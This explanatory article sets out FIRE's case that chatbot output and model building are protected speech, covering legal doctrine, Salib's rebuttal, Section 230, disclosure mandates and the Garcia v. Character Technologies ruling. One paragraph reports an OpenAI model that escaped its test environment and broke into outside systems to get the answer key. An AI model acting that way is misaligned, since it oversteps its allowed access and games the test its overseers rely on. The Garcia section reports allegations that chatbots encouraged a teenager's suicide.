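# FIRE on whether AI outputs and model development are protected speech

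## What is FIRE, and what does it say the First Amendment means for AI?

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is an American free speech organization based in Philadelphia. It argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, covers generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or sound on request. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. FIRE holds that people have a free speech right to create and read a model's output. It also holds that the people who build a model exercise their own free speech rights when they decide what it will and will not produce. FIRE has made these arguments to state legislatures and in court, with briefs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's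 death, and *Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026).

FIRE traces its founding in 1999 to *The Shadow University*, a 1998 book about liberty at American colleges by the historian Alan Charles Kors and the civil liberties lawyer Harvey Silverglate. It was called the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education until June 2022, when FIRE (2022) announced its present name and a $75 million expansion into speech off campus. The group describes itself as nonpartisan. It brings lawsuits and also files amicus ("friend of the court") briefs in cases to which it is not a party.

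### The law behind the argument

The First Amendment restricts only the government. Its text mentions only Congress, but courts also apply it to states and cities. A company that blocks a topic on its chatbot doesn't violate the Constitution, but a legislature that ordered the company to block it would have to defend the order in court.

Less obviously, a court that awards damages counts as government. The Supreme Court settled this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained factual errors, and Alabama argued that the Constitution did not apply to a dispute between private parties. The Court disagreed, because a state that uses its tort law (the law of civil wrongs) to punish speech is using state power. FIRE's Tyler Tone builds on that ruling in *How does the First Amendment govern liability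 for AI?* (2026). Tone notes that one tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and that such suits may end up restricting chatbots more than any statute does.

Tone relies most on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. In 1988 two mushroom hunters trusted an encyclopedia that wrongly listed a mushroom as safe, ate it, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The appeals court held that product liability law covers a book's paper and print but not its ideas, and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The judges based the second holding on tort law and cited "the gentle tug of the First Amendment" as a further reason. They did not hold that the First Amendment barred the claim, so *Winter* helps AI developers but does not guarantee them protection.

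When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny: the law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws pass. A rule that ignores content, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume, faces an easier test. And a few kinds of speech fall outside protection altogether:

- incitement to imminent lawless action
- true threats, meaning serious expressions of an intent to do violence
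- fraud
- defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation
- speech integral to criminal conduct, such as the instructions one robber gives another

FIRE also relies on First Amendment rights other than the right to speak. Coleman (2026), FIRE's legislative counsel, described them in testimony to Kentucky legislators, *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) recognized the right of readers and listeners to receive information. *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) barred compelled speech, in that case a state motto on a license plate. *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) protected anonymous speech. Coleman cited these rights in opposing bills that would limit what a general-purpose chatbot may tell people, make users prove their identity, or put official labels on AI-generated content.

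### People, tools and expressive uses

FIRE states its position most broadly in *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment*, an explainer in question-and-answer form. The explainer is undated, but FIRE most likely wrote it in the second half of 2023, because it treats June 2023 as past and calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024. It quotes two lawyers, David Greene and Alison Schary, who had discussed the same question on FIRE's podcast in January 2023. Volokh (2023), also a guest on that episode, publicized it in *AI and the Law on FIRE's "So To Speak" Podcast*.

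FIRE's argument starts from the premise that "people, not technologies, have rights," so it does not need to show that a chatbot is a speaker or has a mind. People use the printing press, radio and the internet to create and receive information, and the government may not silence them by regulating the machine. FIRE argues that using generative AI to write essays, design images and edit films deserves the same protection. FIRE also notes that courts have long treated computer code as speech. In its explainer, FIRE says only that no legal framework exists to answer whether some future artificial mind might hold rights itself.

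FIRE concludes from this that *any* government restriction on the expressive use of AI must pass strict scrutiny. Taken literally, this goes further than First Amendment doctrine, which applies a less demanding test to rules that don't depend on a message's content. In a statement for the 2025 legislative sessions, FIRE more carefully asked for strict scrutiny of "content-based restrictions".

If only people have rights, we need to know which people a given rule would affect. The explainer sorts them into three groups. Developers include researchers and engineers, those who select the training data, and those who set the "guardrails" against unwanted output. Dataset generators supply the material a model learns from, often without knowing it, and may include anyone who posts on a public blog or solves one of the picture puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. Users write the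 prompts. In *AI & the First Amendment*, Coleman (2026) gave Kentucky's legislators a different list of whom the First Amendment protects, which included developers, deployers (such as a bank or hospital that runs an AI system), users, and "sharers and listeners", but not dataset generators. The change makes sense because the explainer covers who is involved in AI and whom a law might regulate, whereas Coleman was addressing who could object to a law.

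FIRE's position does not cover a good deal of AI regulation. The explainer addresses only expressive use, meaning the use of a technology to create, send or receive information or ideas. FIRE excludes the software that steers a self-driving car and automated screening of job or college applicants. The same program can be covered or not, depending on how it is used. If an applicant writes a cover letter with an LLM and the employer ranks the applicants with the same LLM, FIRE's distinction means that the First Amendment protects writing the letter, while employment law governs the ranking.

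FIRE has not always drawn this line as clearly since then. One of Coleman's slides defines AI outputs as "recommendations, predictions, or decisions generated by AI" and describes them as protected by the First Amendment, citing a Supreme Court case about social media platforms. A decision to reject a job applicant would fit that definition. The written testimony from the same day discusses AI only as a tool for communicating, so the slide looks like loose drafting rather than a new doctrine, but a legislator who read only the slide would see a much broader claim. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center rejected claims that broad at a September 2026 panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), arguing that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive but not everything in AI is speech.

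FIRE has since had to address AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answer questions. In August 2026 Tone distinguished what an AI system says from what it does. Tone's example is an OpenAI model that, during a test of its hacking ability, escaped the test environment and broke into outside systems to find the answer key. A suit over that break-in would target conduct, and Tone is content to leave it to ordinary tort law. Tone concedes that the same model may run both the chatbot and the agent, so the boundary goes "through the middle of a single system". Courts would have to decide in each case whether the claim is about the system's words or its actions.

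### Protection without immunity

When AI output is expressive, the usual exceptions to First Amendment protection apply to it as they would to a blog post or a film. FIRE gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for a story in which Greg Lukianoff, FIRE's president, burns down the FIRE office, and then spreads the story as if it were true. FIRE says the user is exactly as liable for defamation as someone who wrote the story unaided.

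The user has passed a false statement of fact to other people, and it damages Lukianoff's reputation. If Lukianoff counts as a public figure, which seems likely, the rule that grew out of *Sullivan* would also require proof that the user knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A user who asked for a made-up story plainly knew it was false. Neither the use of software nor the First Amendment changes this analysis. If the user had posted the story as an obvious joke, however, the claim would fail because no reasonable reader would take it as fact. FIRE treats threats the same way. A person who generates a picture of themselves maiming someone, then sends it to the target to frighten them, has made a true threat.

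FIRE says deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people, never lose First Amendment protection just because they are realistic, but they can lose it if they involve fraud, defamation or impersonation.

The example suits FIRE because the user supplies the lie. If the user instead asked an innocent question about Lukianoff and the model made up the arson, the user would have done nothing wrong. In its explainer, FIRE answers the question of who is liable for AI-generated expression with "It depends." Schary, a media lawyer, observes there that a plaintiff needs a person to sue, and expects the target to be whoever distributed the speech or whoever owns or develops the system. FIRE accepts that a model's unpredictability does not by itself excuse everyone involved.

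Tone discusses in more detail when a developer might lose a lawsuit. The First Amendment protects a stranger who explains in general terms how people rob banks, but not one who coaches a robber through a particular bank job, including where to stash the money. Plaintiffs now allege that chatbots have given this second kind of help. Tone doubts that many such claims should succeed, since a developer with an enormous number of users cannot foresee what each will do with an answer. Tone allows that repeated warnings to the developer would strengthen a plaintiff's case on foreseeability, but they would not settle whether the developer owed a duty in the first place. Many outside FIRE also accept that protected speech can lead to liability. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that many outputs are speech and that the law may still punish those whose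 content falls outside the First Amendment.

FIRE therefore favors using existing law first. "Fraud is still fraud, whether you use a pen or a keyboard," it writes in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), which places liability on the person who commits the unlawful act rather than on the instrument. That approach works well for the arson story but less well for the invented answer, where the instrument is the source of the falsehood.

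### Watermarks and disclosure

Many legislators want AI-generated material to carry a label, or a watermark that software can detect. FIRE objects that such a requirement is compelled speech. In its explainer, FIRE reasons that the government cannot normally make a painter disclose whether a figure came from a live model or a mannequin, and likewise cannot make people disclose that they used AI. Companies may add watermarks voluntarily. FIRE allows a few exceptions, such as election ads and copyright applications. It also allows for purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures that keep commercial speech from misleading people.

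A defender of labeling would rely on that last exception. "AI made this image" is a purely factual statement, and a court might well uphold a duty to print it in advertising. The same duty is far harder to defend when it applies to a novelist or a political satirist, because their work is not commercial speech in the legal sense.

FIRE has varied in how firmly it objects to mandatory AI disclosures. In the explainer, the rule held "in most cases". In 2025, FIRE told legislators flatly that mandatory watermarks on AI artwork and disclaimers on AI content "violate the First Amendment". By January 2026, FIRE was writing of "serious First Amendment concerns", and Coleman's slides said only that courts often strike down disclosures that are subjective, editorial or overly burdensome. FIRE has kept the same objection but now also applies it to notices telling users that they are talking to an AI,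 and to risk reports that states would require from developers, to the extent that the reports concern expressive output.

FIRE has shifted its emphasis from conceding election disclosure requirements to attacking them. The explainer named election ads as a place where government might compel disclosure. FIRE now cites with approval *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal court struck down California's law on election deepfakes, including its disclosure requirements. FIRE has not expressly dropped the exception for election ads, and the two positions are compatible, since a short factual label on paid ads would burden speech less than California's restrictions did.

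Companies also face these mandates from abroad. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, describes how Anthropic now watermarks the text its models produce to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The First Amendment does not bind the EU, but the technique would matter in an American case because a text watermark works by making certain words slightly more likely than others. A state that required one would be altering the wording itself, which goes further than requiring a notice below the text.

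### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a statute separate from the First Amendment, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed on Facebook can therefore sue whoever wrote the post, but not Facebook. FIRE suggests in the explainer that Section 230 may also protect AI companies, on the reasoning that output depends on the user's prompt and so rests on information from someone other than the company.

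This argument has some force for the arson story, since the accusation came from the user, but very little for an accusation the model invents. The statute does not protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content, and the company's model wrote the sentence. According to Reason, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it would not protect a chatbot company in such a case. An expert told Fortune (2025) that it "almost certainly" would not, and pointed out that the chatbot company Character.AI had not even raised Section 230 in its defense.

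The courts have not settled the matter. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a law firm's survey, describes one 2024 ruling that a platform keeps its immunity when it moderates posts with generative AI, and two others in which a platform might have lost its protection because AI reworked advertisements. Those cases concern AI applied to other people's content, where the defense is easier to make than it is for a chatbot's own answer. Even so, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges have lately grown more reluctant to dismiss suits on immunity grounds.

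FIRE's stronger point is about policy. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230. FIRE warns that such a law would make OpenAI liable for the Lukianoff story merely for giving a user what they asked for, and would probably expose search engines that rely on AI as well. The warning about search is fair, but the one about OpenAI overlooks the limits on liability that would remain without Section 230. Lukianoff would still have to prove fault under ordinary defamation law, and OpenAI could still invoke the First Amendment.

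FIRE has not retracted its reading of Section 230, but it has stopped relying on it in public. In July 2025, Ari Cohn, FIRE's lead counsel for tech policy, called Section 230 "so important" on its *So to Speak* podcast and worried that lawmakers would do the reverse for AI. But FIRE's 2025 and 2026 statements on AI bills, like Coleman's testimony, rest on the Constitution and don't mention Section 230. Congress could repeal Section 230 by ordinary legislation, as some members of both parties want, but it could not repeal the First Amendment that way, so the claim that output is speech is a more durable defense for an AI developer.

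## Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

FIRE holds that only people have rights, so it has to name a person whose rights the government infringes when it restricts a chatbot's answer. That person could be the developer who built the model, the user who wrote the prompt, or anyone who reads or hears the answer. A user who reads the reply to their own prompt is both a speaker and a listener.

FIRE (2025) relied mainly on the rights of the developer and the user in its June 2025 brief in *Garcia*. It filed the brief after the trial judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. FIRE conceded that one could debate whose rights are more directly at stake, but thought the answer made little difference because arranging words into an intelligible message is speech either way.

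Whose speech a chatbot's answer is may strongly affect whether a law restricting it survives. Suppose a state bars chatbots from discussing drug doses. If the answers are the developer's or the user's own speech, the state is restricting a speaker because of content, and strict scrutiny applies. If only the reader's interest is at stake, some scholars think a much weaker test applies, and the law might survive.

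### The speech process

FIRE tries to avoid the choice by arguing that the First Amendment protects the whole "speech process". In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and a footnote treats "creating, distributing, or consuming speech" alike. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which concerned the sale of pharmacy records to drug marketers, the Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech. In *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), a federal appeals court overturned a city's ban on tattoo parlors. It declined to separate the act of tattooing from the tattoo, just as it would not separate the act of writing from the essay.

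The practical reasoning behind these cases is that a government that could regulate each step toward speech would never need to ban the speech itself. FIRE quotes another appeals court's warning about officials "damming the source of speech". It also cites two contrary decisions. In one, *Price v. Garland* (2022), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. applied a weaker test to a permit rule for filming in national parks.

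The speech-process cases help FIRE most when a person is clearly making something. A novelist drafting a chapter with an LLM is in much the same position as the tattoo artist in *Anderson*, and a law that stopped models from producing satire would interfere with the novel. But because a person made the tattoo, *Anderson* doesn't settle whether a chatbot's explanation of gout is anyone's expression, and FIRE still has to identify whose it is.

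### Developers

FIRE begins its argument about developers with how they build a model. They choose the text it learns from and train it on smaller, selected sets of material (fine-tuning). They also rate its trial answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely (reinforcement). Each of these decisions affects what the model produces.

FIRE compares choosing a model's training material and feedback to choosing who marches in a parade. The organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade refused to let a group of gay, lesbian and bisexual Irish Americans march under its own banner, and the Massachusetts courts ordered them to admit it. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because the choice of marchers affects the parade's message. FIRE reasons that training choices affect a model's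 output in the same way, which makes the output expressive.

The comparison is imperfect because parade organizers know who has applied and can turn a group away before it marches, but a developer doesn't see an answer before the user does.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, makes the fullest argument against FIRE's position in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). His central claim is that protected speech must be a communication from someone who has First Amendment rights. He argues that no such person is communicating when ChatGPT answers a question.

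Salib considers whether a chatbot's answer is its developer's speech by contrasting LLMs with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player checks passports for a totalitarian state. The game's designer built it to express a view about such states, whereas the makers of an LLM want a system that can produce almost any text on any subject. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing. Claude, Anthropic's model, told Salib that its favorite Beatle was Paul. Even if everyone at Anthropic preferred George, nobody there would consider that answer a malfunction.

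Salib adds that developers could hardly make an LLM express their own thoughts if they tried. Programmers wrote the rules of older software themselves, but an LLM acquires its rules during training, and they are too complex for anyone to use them to predict what it will say next. Fine-tuning and reinforcement can make a model more polite, or more Buddhist, but they don't determine most of its answers. Salib compares this to a mother who teaches her child to be kind. If the child then says "I love Aunt Jennifer," nobody treats that as a message from the mother, who may not like Jennifer.

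Salib's conclusion is the same when a company owns the model. Corporations have speech rights because the people in them do, so a company can't claim protection for words if none of its people could. The model has no speech rights either, since nonhumans have no constitutional rights under current law. Salib cites a 1983 appeals court ruling that denied those rights to a talking cat.

*Hurley* suggests that the developer's claim can survive without a particular message. The Court said there that a speaker need not have a narrow, clearly stated message, and that the parade's organizers kept their rights even though they had let in a great variety of groups. The child comparison also has a gap, because a child is a person with speech rights whose words stay protected if the mother's claim is denied, while the model's words may have no speaker to defend them if the developer's claim is denied.

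*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), written for TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most regulation of AI output, discusses a real case. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and the public blamed Google, which paused the feature and changed it. Barthold concludes that people understood the pictures as the product of Google's editorial decisions. That is a fair reading, but the episode also supports Salib's argument. Google had not meant to depict Black Nazis, and it paused the feature because the pictures did not convey what it wanted.

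At the September 2026 panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, Megan Iorio said that only some of what developers do is expressive, and that it is difficult to tell which parts are. This view falls between FIRE's position and Salib's. Barthold, on the same panel, defined the expressive category broadly enough to include whether a model has a sense of humor and how firmly it pushes back when a user is wrong.

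Iorio's approach would have a court look at the particular choice a law affects. A company's policy on how its chatbot discusses abortion looks editorial, while its work on reducing arithmetic errors looks like engineering. Salib's view leaves some room for this approach, since Salib allows that fine-tuning might itself be expressive but denies that this turns every later answer into the developer's speech. A developer could then have a stronger objection to a law dictating its chatbot's political slant than to one governing its answers about rootworms, where its objection would be weak.

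### Users

A chatbot ordinarily produces nothing until someone writes a prompt, so FIRE argues that the output includes the user's own expression. Users ask for a menu or a vacation itinerary, read the answer, and steer the next one. In role-play, they help write the story. FIRE compares this to choose-your-own-adventure fiction and cites a passage the Supreme Court quoted in *Brown*, which describes all good literature as interactive because it draws readers in and invites them to quarrel with the characters.

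The law professor Eugene Volokh made a similar argument at a Vanderbilt debate in November 2026. Lensing (2026) reports in *Silicon Speech* that Volokh called output "a joint effort" of the user and the company, and compared the model to a camera. People's right to record in public doesn't depend on the rights of the camera's manufacturer. Alexander Tsesis, another law professor, objected that LLMs lack consciousness, intention and human reasoning. This is a good objection to giving the model rights, but photographers have rights even though their cameras lack all three.

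Salib's objection is harder to answer. Suppose Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain. Betty made the mistake, not Amber, so the poem is Betty's speech. Salib actually got the haiku from GPT-4, and argues that a chatbot user is in Amber's position, so the output isn't the user's speech. People usually prompt a chatbot because they want something they haven't already thought of. Salib notes that the US Copyright Office has used nearly the same reasoning in deciding whether users can copyright AI-generated work.

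The camera comparison therefore works better for some prompts than for others. A photographer sees and chooses the scene, while someone who types "tell me about Belgium" chooses only a subject. But if a user pastes in a letter and asks for a translation, all the ideas in the result are the user's, and it would be odd to say that the user hasn't communicated them. Salib makes an exception for prompts that tell a model to repeat the user's words, but regards them as an unusual way to communicate. Salib sees editing and proofreading as uses of a tool for making speech, and thinks courts should review restrictions on them under intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny.

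Salib agrees that users can adopt output as their own speech. If Amber chants the haiku in the street, the chant is her speech, and so is a slogan that a user takes from a chatbot and posts online. But Salib thinks safety laws would apply earlier, when the model generates the text, before the user has read or endorsed it.

FIRE's speech-process cases are a good reply, because if a law prevents the model from generating the slogan, the user never gets the chance to adopt it. Salib answers that the government may punish an official for leaking a secret, even though a newspaper would have printed it, and that this doesn't regulate the newspaper's speech. The analogy seems weak to the extent that it depends on the official's duty to keep the secret, since nobody breaks a duty when a chatbot drafts a slogan.

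### Listeners

When a chatbot answers a simple factual question, the user has the best speech claim, as a listener. Barthold thinks listeners' rights are the strongest argument for protecting output in general, and deliberately put the companies' rights last at the September panel. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology likewise said at the panel that the speech interests belong particularly to users, who are trying to understand the world through chatbots.

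The main precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law required the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Someone mailed Corliss Lamont a copy of the *Peking Review*, and he objected to having to ask for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it limited the addressee's First Amendment rights, so the Court did not need to find that the publisher in China had any.

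*Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) applies the same idea to AI. Sunstein says a law forbidding AI to say anything negative about the president would be plainly unconstitutional, because the people who interact with the AI have rights even if the AI has none. He would say the same of a law requiring the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives stock answers when shaken, to approve of everything the president does.

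Sunstein considers other ways to reach that result and finds problems with them. One argument is that the First Amendment bans viewpoint discrimination no matter who is speaking, but a court can find a violation only if someone's rights are at stake. Another relies on the rights of the people who built the AI, but their claim weakens as the system becomes more independent. Sunstein suggests that restricting the speech of Frankenstein's monster probably doesn't violate Dr. Frankenstein's rights.

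Even Salib accepts that a listener can have a right to hear speech when the speaker has no right of their own. The dispute is over how much protection the listener's right gives, and it depends largely on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter the country. The Court accepted that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but ruled against them because the government had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for keeping him out.

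Sunstein takes *Kleindienst* as support for listeners and explains the result by the government's unusual power over its borders. Salib takes it as evidence that listening alone gets weak protection, and offers two further cases:

- In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the government tried to deport a union organizer over alleged communist ties. The organizer already lived in the United States, and so had speech rights, and won. Since this was also an immigration case, Salib argues that immigration can't explain why the professors lost.
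- In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), journalists challenged a California prison rule that stopped them from interviewing particular inmates. The Court held that the inmates had no right to face-to-face interviews, and upheld the rule without applying strict scrutiny.

Neither case settles the matter. The law has long treated deporting a resident differently from refusing a visitor, and the Court formally decided *Bridges* by interpreting a statute. *Pell* concerned a prison, where judges also defer heavily to officials. The listener won in *Lamont*, which had neither complication. Salib distinguishes *Lamont* as a case about privacy and compelled speech, because the law made people identify themselves as readers of communist material. That was certainly part of the law's problem, but the Court described the injury as one to the addressee's First Amendment rights.

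*Lamont* does not settle the question for AI, because the magazine was written by people in China, as Barthold acknowledges. Barthold replies that a text's effect on its reader matters, not its source. At the panel, Barthold gave the example of Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans have a right to read. Aristotle was human too, so the example shows only that the author need not hold those rights.

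A related objection is that readers have a right only to whatever remains after the government has regulated the model. Barthold answers with *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books, even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court struck it down, reasoning that nervous booksellers would stock fewer books, leaving the public less to read. The same could happen with chatbots if developers were liable for every answer. But the books in *Smith* had human authors, and the bookseller had rights too, so the case doesn't test a listener's right on its own.

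Sunstein is confident about the law against criticizing the president, but acknowledges that whether the First Amendment protects people seeking to hear from AI "remains an unanswered question". The precedents are best read as giving readers some protected interest in AI output, but the Supreme Court has not decided how strong that interest is when no human wrote the words.

### Safety rules and political pressure

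Salib worries that strong speech protection for output would block laws against catastrophic uses of AI. Regulators can't certify that a model is safe by inspecting its internal calculations, so they have to test what it produces and attach consequences to the results. Users also find ways around a developer's safeguards. A law aimed at instructions for making VX, a nerve agent, might therefore also need to cover instructions for tear gas or rat poison, because a model that provides those may soon provide instructions for more dangerous substances.

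Such a margin is hard to defend under strict scrutiny, which requires a narrowly drawn law. The incitement test would be even harder to meet, because it requires that the speaker intended imminent lawless action, and no one may have intended anything. Salib thinks a ban limited to the most dangerous outputs, such as the VX recipe, might survive even strict scrutiny, so the main disagreement is about the margin. Salib expects that under the weaker tests, rules on deadly outputs would do well, rules on falsehoods would need careful drafting, and rules on bigoted outputs would have the most trouble.

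FIRE worries about what officials would do if AI output had no protection. *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* describes a July 2025 letter to OpenAI from Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general. ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the ranking "objectively" wrong, citing among other things Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem. He threatened to investigate OpenAI for misleading consumers but never sued. FIRE points out that Bailey had also represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which the state accused the Biden administration of pressuring social media companies to remove posts.

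In its *Garcia* brief, FIRE imagined what governments might do next. They could forbid AI systems to write criticism of officials, which activists now use in their campaigns. They could make the systems omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, when a student asks about race in the military. Incumbents could also stop AI from producing campaign materials, which would hurt challengers who can't afford staff.

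These examples are a strong argument against giving output no protection. A ranking of presidents is political opinion, and the Missouri letter shows that at least one official was willing to threaten a company over such a ranking. Sunstein calls the idea that government might regulate AI speech however it likes "an abhorrent conclusion."

But the examples don't establish whose speech the output is, or that every restriction deserves strict scrutiny. FIRE claims that without First Amendment protection "nothing would stop government officials from just mandating outputs." Salib's position doesn't go that far, because Salib would still require a legitimate and genuine reason for restricting what people may hear from an AI. It is hard to think of such a reason for erasing the Tuskegee Airmen. FIRE could fairly answer that this is a weak safeguard, because in *Kleindienst* the government won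 under a law that singled out advocates of communism.

A ruling that output is speech would also not prevent letters like Bailey's, since officials can threaten a company without ever defending the threat in court. FIRE partly recognizes this and proposes a law, the SMART Act, that would make federal officials disclose their communications with chatbot companies about moderating content. Bailey was a Missouri state official, so the law would not have covered his letter, but FIRE also wants states to adopt similar rules.

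FIRE's examples also all involve officials controlling political or historical material, but many of the lawsuits against AI companies are about something else. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense against her claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. A court could rule that the First Amendment doesn't protect help with planning a particular shooting and still strike down a law that made chatbots leave out the Tuskegee Airmen.

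## Why did the Garcia court decline to call chatbot output speech, and how did FIRE respond?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk with chatbots that play characters. Sewell mostly chose characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations were often romantic and sometimes sexual. He grew withdrawn, left his basketball team, and saw a therapist who did not know about the app. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, alleging that the chatbots had made him dependent on them and encouraged his death.

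Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google, which had employed both men and supplied the company with computing power. Two advocacy groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, brought the case for her, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. She claimed that the app was a defective product, that the defendants were negligent and failed to warn of its dangers, and that they deceived users into thinking the characters were real people. Her other claims included wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

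The defendants moved to dismiss, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the chatbots produce. When ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so nobody had yet produced evidence about how the model worked.

Three youth organizations, represented by a University of Colorado law clinic, asked the court to gather that evidence before ruling on the constitutional question. Grigic summarizes their brief in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*. The organizations argued that LLM output isn't speech because it lacks human intent, and compared this to copyright law, which doesn't protect work without a human author. They also argued that First Amendment defenses depend on facts that a court can't find on a motion to dismiss. These arguments conflict, since a court that agreed that output can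 never be speech would have little left to investigate. But the judge could accept the argument about facts without the rest, and she did roughly that.

### The order of 21 May 2025

In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway first considered whether Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. Parties to a lawsuit usually can't assert someone else's rights, but judges make exceptions for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed a beer vendor to challenge an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia's suit would restrict what it could supply to users. She added in a footnote that the chatbot itself has no constitutional rights, citing the same talking-cat case as Salib. FIRE later complained that nobody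 had claimed the chatbot had such rights.

The company still had to show that its users were receiving speech. It relied mostly on comparisons to video game characters and social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway replied that she needed to know how a chatbot resembles those things. In *Brown*, the Court had explained that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Conway found that the defendants hadn't developed their comparison in that way and had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

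FIRE called this an artificial distinction. It said Sewell was talking to a character from a well-known story, and compared the conversation to one with an actor dressed as that character. FIRE seems right about the features *Brown* listed, since role-play on Character.AI has characters, dialogue and usually some plot. But people write a video game's dialogue, and an actor is a person, so the comparison, like the tattoo case, doesn't settle whether words are speech when no person wrote them.

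Garcia had argued that speech requires someone who intends to express something. The defendants answered that courts ask about intent only in cases about conduct, such as flag burning. Conway agreed that the test comes from those cases, but she reasoned that it is meant to determine whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve protection, which implies that speech is itself expressive. She therefore asked whether the chatbot's output was expressive, even though it consisted of words.

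Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority said a platform's choices about which posts to display can be expressive. Barrett agreed, and said that an algorithm written to remove posts supporting a particular position carries out a human choice. She was less sure about a platform that has an AI tool remove "hateful" posts and relies on an LLM to decide which posts are hateful. She asked whether any human would have made an expressive choice in that case, but did not answer.

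Conway wrote that Character.AI's output "appears more akin to the latter at this stage of the litigation." She was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech," and cited another Florida ruling that had declined to dismiss a claim at an early stage while the law was unsettled.

Conway then had to decide whether the app was a product, since Florida's strict liability rules apply only to products. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, so she allowed the product claims only to the extent that they concerned defects in the app. Garcia had complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, and didn't let them exclude indecent material. She also complained that the characters had human mannerisms, such as stuttering and typing "Uhm", which, unlike the other problems, the company couldn't fix without changing what the characters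 say.

Conway dismissed only the emotional distress claim and let the rest proceed, including claims that Google had supplied a component of the app and aided the company's wrongdoing.

### FIRE asks for an early appeal

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually can't appeal until the case is over. One exception, 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), allows an interlocutory appeal, meaning one taken before the end, if three conditions hold:

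- the order turns on a controlling question of law
- there is substantial room to disagree about the answer
- an immediate appeal may materially speed up the end of the case

The trial judge has to certify that the order qualifies, and the appeals court can still refuse to hear it. Character Technologies asked Conway for that certification, and FIRE supported the request in its June 2025 brief, signed by Ari Cohn.

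FIRE argued that the order met all three conditions. It said that whether LLM output is speech is a question of "pure, abstract law", which an appeals court could answer without a factual record. To show room for disagreement, it cited the appeals courts that protect the process of creating speech and the contrary decisions from Washington, D.C. It said a ruling for the company might end the case, and a ruling against the company would at least narrow the issues.

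FIRE's other reason for hurrying was that early decisions about a new technology tend to last. It cited *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first appeals court decision to interpret Section 230. The court held that the statute protected AOL even if AOL had known about harmful posts, and hundreds of other courts adopted its reasoning. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. FIRE wrote that *Zeran* still governed "nearly two decades later", but the gap was 28 years, which strengthens its point.

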